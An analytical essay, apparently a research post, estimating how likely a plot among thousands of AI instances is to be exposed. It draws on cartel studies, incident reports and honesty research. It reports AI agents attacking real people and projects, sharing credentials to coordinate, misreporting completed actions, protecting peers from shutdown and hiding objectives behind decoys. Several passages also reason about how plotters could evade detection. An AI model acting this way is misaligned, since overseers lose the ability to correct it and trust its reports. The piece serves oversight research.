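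Researchers have estimated how often other kinds of hidden wrongdoing are discovered. *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) applies a method from ecology to cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices. An ecologist who tags 100 fish, later catches 50 and finds tags on ten can infer that the lake holds about 500. Ormosi treated firms that European authorities had caught more than once like recaptured fish, and estimated that fewer than one cartel in five is discovered. The true share may be lower, because firms that have never been caught are probably harder to catch.

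Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, instead used a sudden increase in scrutiny. After the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients were examined more closely, which exposed older frauds. The comparison suggests that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. Both estimates show that known cases can be a minority, but neither gives a leak rate per person, and both include detection by outsiders as well as insiders.

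An AI developer that has never found a plot faces the same difficulty. If *pd* is 1 in 100,000, a month-long plot of 30,000 instances would almost certainly have been exposed, so finding nothing is strong evidence that there was none. If *pd* is 1 in 10 million, the plot would stay hidden 91% of the time, so finding nothing is very weak evidence. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity could help as Andersen's collapse did, because comparing its findings with what monitors flagged at the time would give a rough idea of how much the monitors miss.

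### From people to copies of a model

The basic arithmetic for people also applies to instances. Chances to slip, carelessly or deliberately, accumulate with members and time, and the corrected formula handles a plot whose membership changes. The leak rates are harder to apply. Spread over a year, Grimes's lowest rate is about 1.1 in 100 million per person-day, a fifth of the rate at which 30,000 instances would have a 95% chance of keeping a secret for a month. At Grimes's rate, their risk of exposure over that month would be only 1%. At the FBI rate it would be 45%, and if only 300 people knew about PRISM, the rate for those 300 would give a risk of 64%. A person's day is also a poor match for an instance's, which may contain a thousand recorded decisions.

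When members of a human conspiracy die or lose touch, most of what they know is usually lost. An AI instance may finish within hours, but if the developer keeps its transcript, someone can still find a slip in it months later. The risk of exposure can therefore continue after every instance has stopped running. Grimes leaves out discovery by outsiders because, he argues, it would only make the conspiracies he models fail sooner. For AI agents, discovery by a monitor may well be the main route to exposure, so a leak rate based on human insiders would miss much of the risk.

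Some critics of Grimes say that conspirators can hide a plot from most of their colleagues. In the 2021 paper, he replies that this fails for scientific fraud because independent researchers check one another's results and would either expose the fraud or have to join it. This reply also works less well for AI. Instances that review other instances' code could do the same checking, but if they are copies of the same model, they may be less independent than rival scientists.

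The assumption of independence fits people much better than it fits copies of a model. NSA employees have different upbringings, consciences and grudges, so one person's decision to talk is fairly weak evidence about whether the next person will. Copies share their weights and training, so their slips may be correlated. A daily slip rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that three of 30,000 instances slip on a typical day, or that none slips for 27 years and then all of them slip on the same day.

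## Whether copies slip separately or all together

A large number of instances can make up for a low slip rate more easily than for correlation between copies. When copies tend to stay silent together, having thirty times as many may add only a few percentage points to the chance that any of them slips. The assumption that copies slip independently is therefore the weakest part of the calculation.

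### What drives copies apart or together

Copies of a model behave differently because they have different tasks and contexts, and because each token is sampled at random. But random sampling makes copies differ only when the model gives more than one outcome a meaningful probability. If the model gives a step that would reveal the plot a probability of 1 in a trillion, almost certainly no copy will take it, even among thousands.

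Copies share the same weights, so they tend to respond in the same way, especially to the same cue, such as a confusing instruction that a developer sends to every agent. Copies can also influence one another. An instance that reads about another's forbidden shortcut may take it too, and an instance that finds a warning to keep quiet may become more careful.

AISI came across several of these effects in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise, in which agents built on seven models had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a simulated network. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's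 Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Nine of AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 went out of bounds, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). The other 34 did not, although they used the same weights. Chance was not the only difference, because in some of the 122 runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

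The totals are a poor way to compare the two models. AISI notes that the 19 actions fall into a few connected chains, most of them the work of one Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that the report does not show that the two models ran under the same conditions.

According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the task it had set them, and its account contains no sign of a secret plan against their developers. The runs are evidence of how much copies can differ when they break rules, but copies might differ more or less than this when keeping a secret.

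The runs also show two ways copies can end up doing the same thing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that four separate Mythos 5 runs independently used public relay services to make attack tools on the test machine reachable from the internet. Copies also influenced one another through GitHub, the code-sharing site, where some agents used accounts that others had created. One Mythos 5 agent had posted its login details there for others in the same test to find, and it later left them instructions for coordinating. The 10 runs therefore can't be treated as 10 independent events.

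#### Copies with the same history

The most serious case was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. One Mythos 5 agent tried to get such code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. Anthropic later restarted the model many times from one point in that agent's transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The weights clearly mattered, but so did the history. The attack came mainly from one agent among 43 fresh starts, yet it became the usual outcome when all the copies started from the same record of earlier work.

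Editing that record could also change what most of the copies did at once. When Anthropic added a warning to the agent's notes that its actions might harm real people, the share of replays that began the attack fell from 83% to 13%, according to Infobae. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when it was given explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic's explanation is that the agent's own progress notes made it look as though someone had already checked what it was doing.

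AISI ran a similar experiment with a "compaction summary", a short account of an agent's work so far that replaces the full record. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This looks inconsistent with the drop to 13% in Anthropic's experiment. The difference may be because AISI's summaries described an attack that was already further along.

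For a plot, this means that instances that inherit the same notes are probably much more alike than instances that start fresh. Thousands of copies may all become careless if they read in their notes that nobody is watching, or all become careful if the notes emphasize secrecy.

#### The September simulation

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of how often OpenAI's models carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody asked for. This time the whole environment was simulated, so no real system was at risk. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the filters switched off. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. These attacks were not plots either. AISI considers the main limitation to be that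 the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

About seven in ten Astra runs ended without a completed attack, so copies in the same test again had different outcomes. But Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. If a company sent the same reply to thousands of working agents, it could lead many of them to attack at once.

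An average rate from one test, such as 29.2%, cannot show how correlated the slips in a plot would be. The correlation depends on how much the same model's rate varies between workplaces, and the rate could be zero in one and 60% in another.

### A slip chance that all copies share

The beta-binomial model is a standard way to describe events that tend to happen together. Here it assumes that all copies have the same chance of slipping, *p*, but that *p* itself is uncertain, because it depends on their weights and on circumstances that affect them all. The calculation has three steps:

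1. Draw *p* from a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two settings, α and β. The average value of *p* is α/(α + β).
2. Let each of *N* instances slip with probability *p*, independently of the others.
3. Average the result over all the values that *p* could have taken.

If α is 0.01 and β is 9.99, the average slip chance is 0.01/10, or 0.001, but *p* is rarely close to this average. In about 90% of draws, *p* is below one in a million, and almost certainly none of a thousand instances will slip. In about 2% of draws, *p* is above one in a hundred and averages about 5%, so around 50 of the thousand instances slip.

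The third step leads to a simple product:

chance that no instance slips = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *N* − 1)/(α + β + *N* − 1)

Each fraction is the probability that one instance stays silent. For the first instance, it is 9.99/10. That instance's silence is slight evidence that *p* is low, so the probability for the next instance rises to 10.99/11. By the thousandth instance, after 999 silences, it is 1008.99/1009. Multiplying all the fractions gives a 95.4% chance that no instance slips, which leaves a 4.6% chance of at least one slip.

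If 1,000 instances slipped independently, with the same average probability of 0.1% each, the chance of at least one slip would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For the 1,000 correlated instances, the chance is only 4.6%, about the same as for 47 independent ones. Increasing their number to 30,000 raises the chance to only 7.7%, about the same as for 81 independent instances.

Even a low correlation can produce this effect. In the example, the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), or about 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that two instances always do the same thing. The next table keeps the average slip chance at 0.001 for 1,000 instances and varies only how strongly one slip predicts another.

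| Chance that a second instance slips if one has | Chance of at least one slip | Average number of slips when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 63% | 1.6 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 2 |
| 1.1% | 21% | 4.7 |
| 9.2% (the example) | 4.6% | 22 |
| 50% | 0.75% | 134 |
| 100% (all or none) | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The settings in the example are illustrative, not measured. The table suggests they would be hard to measure precisely enough, since a developer would need to know whether one slip raises the chance of another from 0.1% to 1% or to 10%. Both chances are small, but they lead to very different conclusions about the plot.

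The same product can also describe influence between instances. Suppose each instance sees what earlier ones did and tends to copy them, so that one slip raises the next instance's chance of slipping from 0.1% to 9.2%. The number of slips can then have exactly the same distribution as it would with a shared *p*. Investigators can't tell from a count of slips whether copies slipped together because they had a common cause or because one influenced another. They would have to read the transcripts, as AISI did to find out which agents had picked up another's login details.

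### Long silences and sudden bursts

The average is one slip per thousand instances in every row of the table, but correlation concentrates the slips in fewer plots, with more slips in each. If a single slip is enough to reveal a plot, correlation makes exposure less likely, because most plots whose copies slip together would produce no slips.

Correlated slips can make exposure more likely if people need to see several before they understand what is happening. Suppose they dismiss up to four odd actions as ordinary errors but recognise a plot once they see five. If the thousand instances slip independently, the chance that five or more slip is about 0.4%. In the correlated example it is about 2.6%, seven times as high.

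Correlation also reduces the chance of exposure less when detection is poor. If people have a 10% chance of detecting and understanding each slip, the chance of exposure is 9.5% with independent slips and about 2.4% in the correlated example. This is a fourfold drop, while the chance of any slip occurring falls almost fourteenfold. The drop is smaller because correlated slips come in a burst, so people can miss most of them and still understand one. This assumes that people judge each slip separately. If the same blind spot in a monitor hides them all, a burst of 22 may be no easier to notice than a single slip.

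A burst must also come early enough for the developer to act on it. If thousands of agents all misbehaved on the day the plot began, they would be hard to overlook, but the developer might have only minutes to respond.

A longer plot adds more to the risk of a slip if the shared cause changes along the way. If the thousand instances from the example run for 30 days and *p* takes a new value every day, the chance of at least one slip is about 75%. If one draw of *p* lasts the whole month, the chance is 7.7%, the same as for 30,000 instances on a single day. A confusing instruction that the developer later corrects is closer to the daily draw. A tendency in the weights lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model, and it could keep every copy silent until then.

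Developers can reduce the correlation by putting instances in different circumstances. If the thousand instances work in ten groups of a hundred, and each group has an independent draw of *p*, the chance of at least one slip on a given day rises from 4.6% to about 22%. The real gain would be smaller, because all ten groups would still have the same weights. Using several different models would reduce the correlation more, which somewhat supports Drexler's advice to have different systems check one another.

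### The first instance to act

An instance can act prematurely, starting its part of the plot before the others are ready, only if the copies diverge. If they all start at the same bad moment, the plot may fail, but no single member has exposed it in advance.

In a group where any member can act alone, the most optimistic one tends to act first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of an initiative with a random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it positive, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is the same formula as for independent slips, with an error of judgement as the slip.

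The effect is large even in small groups. If the true value is one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) below zero, a single agent has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

A plot with a thousand members can have this problem even when the right decision is much clearer. Suppose the plot is so far from ready that an instance would act early only if it overestimated the prospects by at least three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, any one instance has about a 0.135% chance of making such a mistake. With 1,000 independent estimates, the chance that at least one instance acts early is about 74%.

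In Bostrom and colleagues' model, every agent wants the best for the group and no agent is biased towards action. Giving all the copies the same goal would therefore not remove the problem, which comes from differences in what they believe. Instances with separate contexts can easily come to believe different things. The Mythos 5 agent behind the supply-chain attack had badly misread its situation. As The Hacker News describes, the name of a stranger's project matched a keyword from the exercise, and another developer's email domain matched an entry in the agent's own network records. The agent built a plan from these coincidences to attack software that had nothing to do with the test.

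Copies of one model may also make the same misjudgement, which reduces the chance that one of them acts alone. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a source they all share, the chance that at least one of the thousand acts early falls from 74% to about 17%. When any do, an average of about eight act instead of two. If they share the whole error, the chance is 0.135%, the same as for a single copy, and all of them act together.

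#### How plotters could avoid acting early

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a rational agent would allow for the chance that its estimate is the highest in the group, much as a careful bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth. In one of their examples, an agent should act only if it estimates the value to be above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. For the thousand plotters, keeping the risk of an early start to 5% would mean raising the threshold from three standard deviations to about 3.9.

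To set the right threshold for acting, each instance would need a fair idea of how many others there were, but it cannot see its copies. An instance that believed it had ten accomplices would set the threshold too low if it had a thousand. A higher threshold also makes the plotters slower to act when the plot is ready, and the longer they wait, the more chances they have to slip in other ways.

The instances could instead compare their estimates. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational agents cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and each one's conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this applies to most human disagreements, partly because people start from different assumptions. Copies of one model come much closer to sharing the same assumptions. But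 they would still have to exchange their conclusions, and if the developer stores transcripts, a discussion of when to start would be among the most revealing parts.

The plotters could avoid both problems by tying the start to a public event, such as the release of a certain product. They would then not need a careful estimate or a last-minute message, although an instance might still misread the news or receive it late. The shared signal would make the copies more correlated and leave the developer with little or no warning.

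Some plots also fail if a single member holds back. Bostrom and colleagues include this in the unilateralist's curse because the same arithmetic applies when any one agent can spoil a plan, except that the outcome then depends on the most pessimistic member. A plot that needs all thousand instances could therefore fail because one starts too soon or because one never starts. Starting early gives a monitor something to notice, but an instance that does nothing may stop the plot without revealing it, unless it also tells someone why.

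## An instance that tells humans

An instance that explains why it refused to join a plot can tell investigators which files the others changed and why. A monitor would have to piece this together from scattered actions. Since 2025, researchers have tested in several ways whether models make such disclosures, and the results range from no admissions to almost complete honesty.

### Four kinds of self-report

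Suppose an instance knows that it and several copies have left a gap in a security filter. It might tell an employee without being asked, or keep quiet until an investigator asks and then answer truthfully. If the developer requires every agent to finish its work with an account of its own conduct, the instance might mention the gap there. It might also report the other instances, with or without admitting its own part.

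Evidence about one kind of self-report does not settle how often the others happen, because each requires something different of the instance. To volunteer information, an instance has to think of reporting, judge the matter serious enough and find someone to tell. A direct question removes these obstacles. It also makes a denial an outright lie, so a model that avoids false statements but rarely volunteers awkward truths may be more likely to disclose when asked. An instance required to give an account is under similar pressure, but leaving something out of a long account is easier than denying it to an investigator. An instance that readily admits its own mistakes may still protect its copies.

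### Answering a direct question

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an ordinary job and a secret one, and told it to keep the secret one strictly confidential. In one of their four tasks, it had to organise a day trip to a national park while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The researchers produced 20 transcripts for each task and asked each question ten times per transcript. This gave the model 800 chances to admit that it had a hidden objective, and it never did.

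They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges unrelated to secret objectives. In each, the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether it had answered correctly. After this training, it admitted nearly every hidden objective, and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. Further questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

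This worked only when the model made the mistakes itself. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained it only to admit them, later questioning recovered no details.

A real plotter would probably be less forthcoming. The secret objective in these tests came from the model's instructions, so confessing meant disobeying an order rather than giving up an aim of its own. The training also made the model less obedient in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the operator's, it followed the operator's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause. They also warn that a model might acquire an objective in training without being able to put it into words.

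A developer could use the method without changing its working agents. In another test, the researchers gave the trained model transcripts that ordinary GPT-4.1 had produced and questioned it as if it had done the work. It detected slightly fewer hidden objectives and recovered noticeably fewer details, but still far more than ordinary GPT-4.1 had revealed. One copy trained to be candid could therefore help explain what less candid copies had done, as long as their transcripts contained enough information.

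Other work also suggests that fairly general training can make models more honest. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a collection of models that lie. The best methods involved fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. Even without these methods, models differ in how much they reveal. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details under ordinary questioning, while GPT-4.1 revealed none.

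### Completing a required account

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after every answer, reporting how well it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated to get a good score could admit it and keep the score. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

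The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it does not mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its violations. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden 22% of its violations.

Keeping the rewards separate also removes only one motive for lying. A confession that exposed a plot would have consequences outside training, because the developer would probably stop the plot. A model that wanted the plot to succeed would therefore still have a reason to leave it out of its confession.

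Agents without such training can give badly wrong accounts. *The Agent Knew* (October 2026) describes agents that exceeded their authority and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. When the request was denied, they reported that they had been unable to finish, although the action had already succeeded. The false accounts continued when the researchers put the true activity log into the agents' contexts, so ignorance does not explain them.

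Requiring written accounts can help expose a plot even when its members lie, because each account gives investigators a specific claim to compare with the logs. A contradiction between the two is itself a slip. Anyone who read only the request and the final account would think the agent was careful.

### Speaking up without being asked

Developers can also train models to be open before anyone questions them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025). The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles before acting. These principles prohibited covert action and required the models to share their reasoning and intentions with humans.

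The researchers then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, across more than 180 environments. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. At those rates, o3 would still take about 120 covert actions in 30,000 runs, compared with 3,900 before training. The environments were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures are not estimates for everyday work. The models often recognised that they were in a test, and the researchers found that this made them behave better, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

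The study is better evidence about how many copies would join a plot than about whether one would reveal it. A model that takes no covert action itself may still not report a copy that does. None of the OpenAI agents that cooperated without permission in July 2026 appears to have told a human.

Models sometimes report wrongdoing by the people they work for. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) staged cases of misconduct and gave agents tools for contacting outsiders, such as regulators. The rate at which agents did so varied widely between model families. Agents contacted outsiders substantially more often when told to act morally, and less often when they had a more complex task, extra tools or a detailed procedure to follow. Agents that write code inside an AI company usually have complex tasks and many tools, so they may be less likely to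 speak up than agents in a simple test.

An agent that discovers misconduct may also have to choose whom to report. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that, unlike an employee, an agent has at least two masters, the company that produced it and the person using it. It might report either of them, or other agents, and developers may want to encourage only some of these reports. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four alignment failures in current agents, including the coaching of whistleblowers. If developers train models to interfere less in their customers' affairs, the models might also become slower to report one another. Developers could reduce this risk by giving agents a clear channel for reporting other agents and telling them when to use it.

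### Reporting a copy

An instance that reports its copies is likely to get them shut down, and some models resist the shutdown of other AIs. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* covers tests of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (April 2026), written when the study covered seven models, describes a test in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI.

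The researchers only told the models about past interactions with the other AI, or "peer", and did not ask them to protect it. All eight models still protected it in some tests, for example by putting deliberate errors in their answers, disabling the shutdown process or copying model weights elsewhere. The highest rate was 99%. Rates were higher for peers that had been more cooperative, although the models sometimes protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

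This is a bad sign for the exposure argument, because members of a plot have a history of cooperating. But the tests were about carrying out a shutdown, and a model that would not delete a copy might still report it.

The reason for the behaviour matters too. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers consider several explanations, including imitation of how humans protect one another, a general aversion to harming other agents, and something like solidarity among AIs. If the cause is an aversion to harm, a promise to store the reported copies instead of deleting them might make an instance more willing to speak, but solidarity would be harder to overcome.

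### Asking many copies

A developer that doubts whether any one instance will tell the truth can question many of them. If each questioned copy is honest with chance *h*, and their answers are independent, then asking *m* copies yields at least one honest answer with chance

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵐ

If each copy has a 5% chance of answering honestly (*h* = 5%), asking 14 copies gives roughly even odds of at least one honest answer, and asking 59 gives a 95% chance. If *h* is 1%, a 95% chance requires asking 299 copies.

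These copies must all know about the plot. If only 30 of 30,000 instances know and the developer picks 59 at random, the chance of picking at least one that knows is about 6%. The developer would do better to question instances that worked on the same code as a suspicious one.

Correlated answers make extra questioning much less useful. If there is a 90% chance that no copy would ever confess and a 10% chance that each would confess half the time, *h* still averages 5%, but asking 59 copies gives only a 10% chance of at least one honest answer. The 800 unsuccessful attempts with GPT-4.1 look more like this case. Changing the model through training worked far better than repeating the question.

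### When an innocent instance confesses

Models also say false things about themselves, and with thousands of instances, even a low rate of false confessions can make a true one hard to identify. Suppose a developer questions 30,000 instances, 30 of which belong to a plot. Members confess 98% of the time and innocent instances 1% of the time, roughly the best rates Li and colleagues achieved. The developer would get about 29 true confessions and 300 false ones, so only about 9% of the confessions would be true.

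A second round of questions would leave about 29 true confessions and three false ones if the errors in the two rounds were independent. The errors probably would not be independent, because whatever led an innocent instance to confess the first time, such as a confusing task, would still be in its context.

Unprompted reports have the same problem. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which 30,000 instances run for a month, the developer initially puts the chance of a plot at 0.1%, and a real plot would certainly produce at least one report.

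| False reports per instance in a month | Chance of at least one false report | Chance of a plot, given at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 0.38% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 25% |

At the highest rate in the table, the developer should expect a false report in almost any month, so receiving a report is hardly evidence of a plot. Running more instances makes it more likely that one will expose a real plot, but it also produces more false reports, which make a true one harder to recognise.

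The developer can judge a report by its details as well as its source. If an instance names the file with the gap in it, an engineer can check that file, and if the gap is there, the general rate of false confessions matters much less. A vague statement that other copies are planning something gives the engineer little to check.

Even a specific confession can mislead if it admits to something less serious. Li and colleagues tested this by giving models a harmless decoy objective to admit to if they accidentally revealed that they had a second aim. With Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote the opening words of a confession and let the model continue. This recovered every detail of the secret objective when there was no decoy. When there was one, the model mentioned it in at least 97% of trials, and the share of true details fell by 40 to 48% in three of the four tasks. The decoy worked less well with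 GPT-4.1 trained to confess, which mentioned it in 10 to 32% of trials.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* warns that malicious actors could exploit a reporting channel to obtain privileged information. Members of a plot might also use one to falsely accuse honest instances, or to send so many false alarms that people stopped reading them, though a sudden flood of reports would attract attention.

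### Paying for disclosure

If instances have little reason to reveal a plot, a developer could reward them for doing so. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris propose paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves while they are too weak to take over. They imagine a model in 2028 that has automated software engineering. It secretly wants power but sees no realistic way to get it, so it mostly behaves well and occasionally sabotages safety research. Nobody discovers this, and the company later deploys a more capable misaligned model that does take over.

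Under the proposed deal, the company would donate money to a foundation that serves the first model's interests. In return, the model would demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage and reveal what it knew, including security flaws and any signals that its copies use to collude. Most of the money would probably stay in trust until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept the deal.

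The authors count a model as "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining substantial control of the future. Such a model will soon be obsolete, and its successors may have different goals and no wish to reward it. A simple comparison shows why it might accept a reward for disclosing the plot. Let *V* be the value to the model of a successful plot, *s* the chance of success if it stays silent, *R* the value of the reward, and *c* the model's estimate of the chance that people will pay. Ignoring any punishment for failure, disclosure is better for the model if *cR* is greater than *sV*.

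Suppose a model values the plot's success at 100 (*V*) and thinks the plot has a 1% chance of succeeding (*s*). Staying silent is then worth 1 to it. If humans offer a reward worth 5 for telling them, and the model sees a 50% chance of receiving it, the offer is worth 2.5 and the model should accept. If it sees only a 10% chance, the offer is worth 0.5 and it should refuse. A stronger model that thinks the plot has a 10% chance of succeeding would need a reward worth more than 20, given a 50% chance of receiving it.

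The size of the plot affects this comparison through *s*. An instance that expects its accomplices to slip up should think the plot has little chance of success, which makes the reward more attractive. A plot may therefore be vulnerable to disclosure partly because its members expect one another to give it away.

#### The first cartel member to confess

Competition authorities rely on a similar effect. Under US leniency rules, the first company to report a cartel and cooperate with investigators can escape criminal prosecution, while the other members remain liable. A company that suspects another member is about to confess therefore has a strong reason to confess first. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) found that the number of cartels US authorities discovered rose after they strengthened these rules in 1993, then fell below its earlier level. This pattern fits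 a policy that first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

A developer might need to pay only one or a few members of a plot to inform on it. Redwood Research illustrates this with the opposite case of a city under siege, which could not afford to buy the loyalty of every resident who might betray it.

But companies in a cartel have separate finances and interests. If copies of a model all want the same thing and the reward serves that goal, none gains by confessing first. An instance also may not last long enough to enjoy its own reward, and the threat of shutdown means little to one that will finish its task within the hour. Instances would race to confess more as cartel members do if each cared about what happened to it in particular.

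Since copies tend to reason alike, an offer might also bring either a burst of reports or none at all.

### Whether an AI would believe the offer

Companies often test their models in invented situations, so a model offered money for a confession has good reason to think the offer is a test. The model also takes most of the risk in a negotiation. Redwood Research notes that humans may learn the model's secrets and remember them, while the model will by default forget the conversation. No court would enforce the agreement on the model's behalf, which is one reason to involve a foundation that can sign contracts and has a duty to honour them.

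Lukas Finnveden makes three proposals for gaining a model's trust in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*:

- Companies would not deceive models about offers of this kind, even in experiments.
- They would choose a particular piece of text, an "honesty string", and never lie to a model when it is present. Filters would stop customers from using it.
- They would compensate models for harm that they suffered by helping people, especially if someone had deceived them.

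The second proposal would let companies keep running most of their tests with invented situations by leaving the string out of those tests. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. Only certain staff could use the honesty markers, an official would review every use each quarter, and the company would keep the weights of models it had deployed so that it could compensate them later. The draft also acknowledges that developers select all the information their models have seen, a difficulty that no rule can fully remove. A model that suspected its developer of faking an offer might also suspect it of faking the honesty policy.

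A company can also build trust by keeping small promises. Redwood Research recommends trying deals with current models and paying them as promised. An experiment with a false offer might show how models respond, but later models that learned of the deception would have less reason to believe a real offer.

### Whether it would want what humans can give

An AI may believe an offer and still turn it down. A model that wants some computing time or a donation to animal welfare would be cheap to satisfy. One that wants control of the long-term future might refuse any amount of money, and the people making the offer could not promise it a share of that future. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that no company has the authority to negotiate for humanity, and that people might reasonably refuse to help an AI whose aims they find abhorrent. Deals could also be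 useful only for a short time. If AI improves quickly, a model may go from being so well controlled that no deal is needed to being so powerful that it would not accept one.

Its author is less than 80% confident that there will be a large, clearly recognisable range of terms both sides would accept. But the barriers seldom rule out a deal on their own, and a better offer can make up for some doubt about payment.

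Rewards could also increase the number of false confessions. Redwood Research expects that some models would accept a deal even though they had never schemed, perhaps because they had read about such deals in their training data. If payment doubled the rate of false reports without producing more true ones, each report would be weaker evidence. One remedy is to pay only for evidence, but a misaligned model that has done nothing wrong yet may have none. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence, since the admission alone would not persuade sceptics.

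In the deals that seem easiest to carry out, people ask the AI for something they can check at once and reward it promptly, so neither side has to trust the other for long. *A taxonomy of barriers* gives the example of a scheming model that its developer has already withdrawn from use. The developer would ask it to go through the records of its instances and point out where they had secretly worked together to sabotage safety research. The model would lose little by answering because it would have no plot left to protect, and people could check each passage it pointed to.

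## Finding one bad transcript among thousands

If no model will point out the incriminating passages, the developer has to find them itself. It can look for misbehavior on test tasks before release and in transcripts of real work afterwards. Even a large search of either kind can miss a rare failure, which may still happen many times when thousands of instances work all day.

### What a clean set of tests rules out

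Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and the model never misbehaves. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure, so the tests rule out rates above 0.1% at 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, as about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

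A failure rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 failures in a million runs. The clean tests aren't evidence that the rate is that high, but they can't rule it out. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take three million clean tests, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that ruling out one in a billion would take roughly three billion.

Clean results are still informative when the failure is fairly common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this with a test suite of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model complies with 1% or 0.5% of such requests. After 520 refusals, the developer should be about 93% confident in the lower rate. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at a rate of 1%. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result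 raises the developer's confidence in the lower one only from 50% to 56%, and at rates around one in 100,000 it changes almost nothing.

Improving a test can reveal more than running more tests. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a test draws a harmful response from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. A harmless response is therefore nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The developer would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence about whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. By the same reasoning, one convincing opportunity to join a plot could reveal more than thousands of routine coding tasks, if the model believes the opportunity is real.

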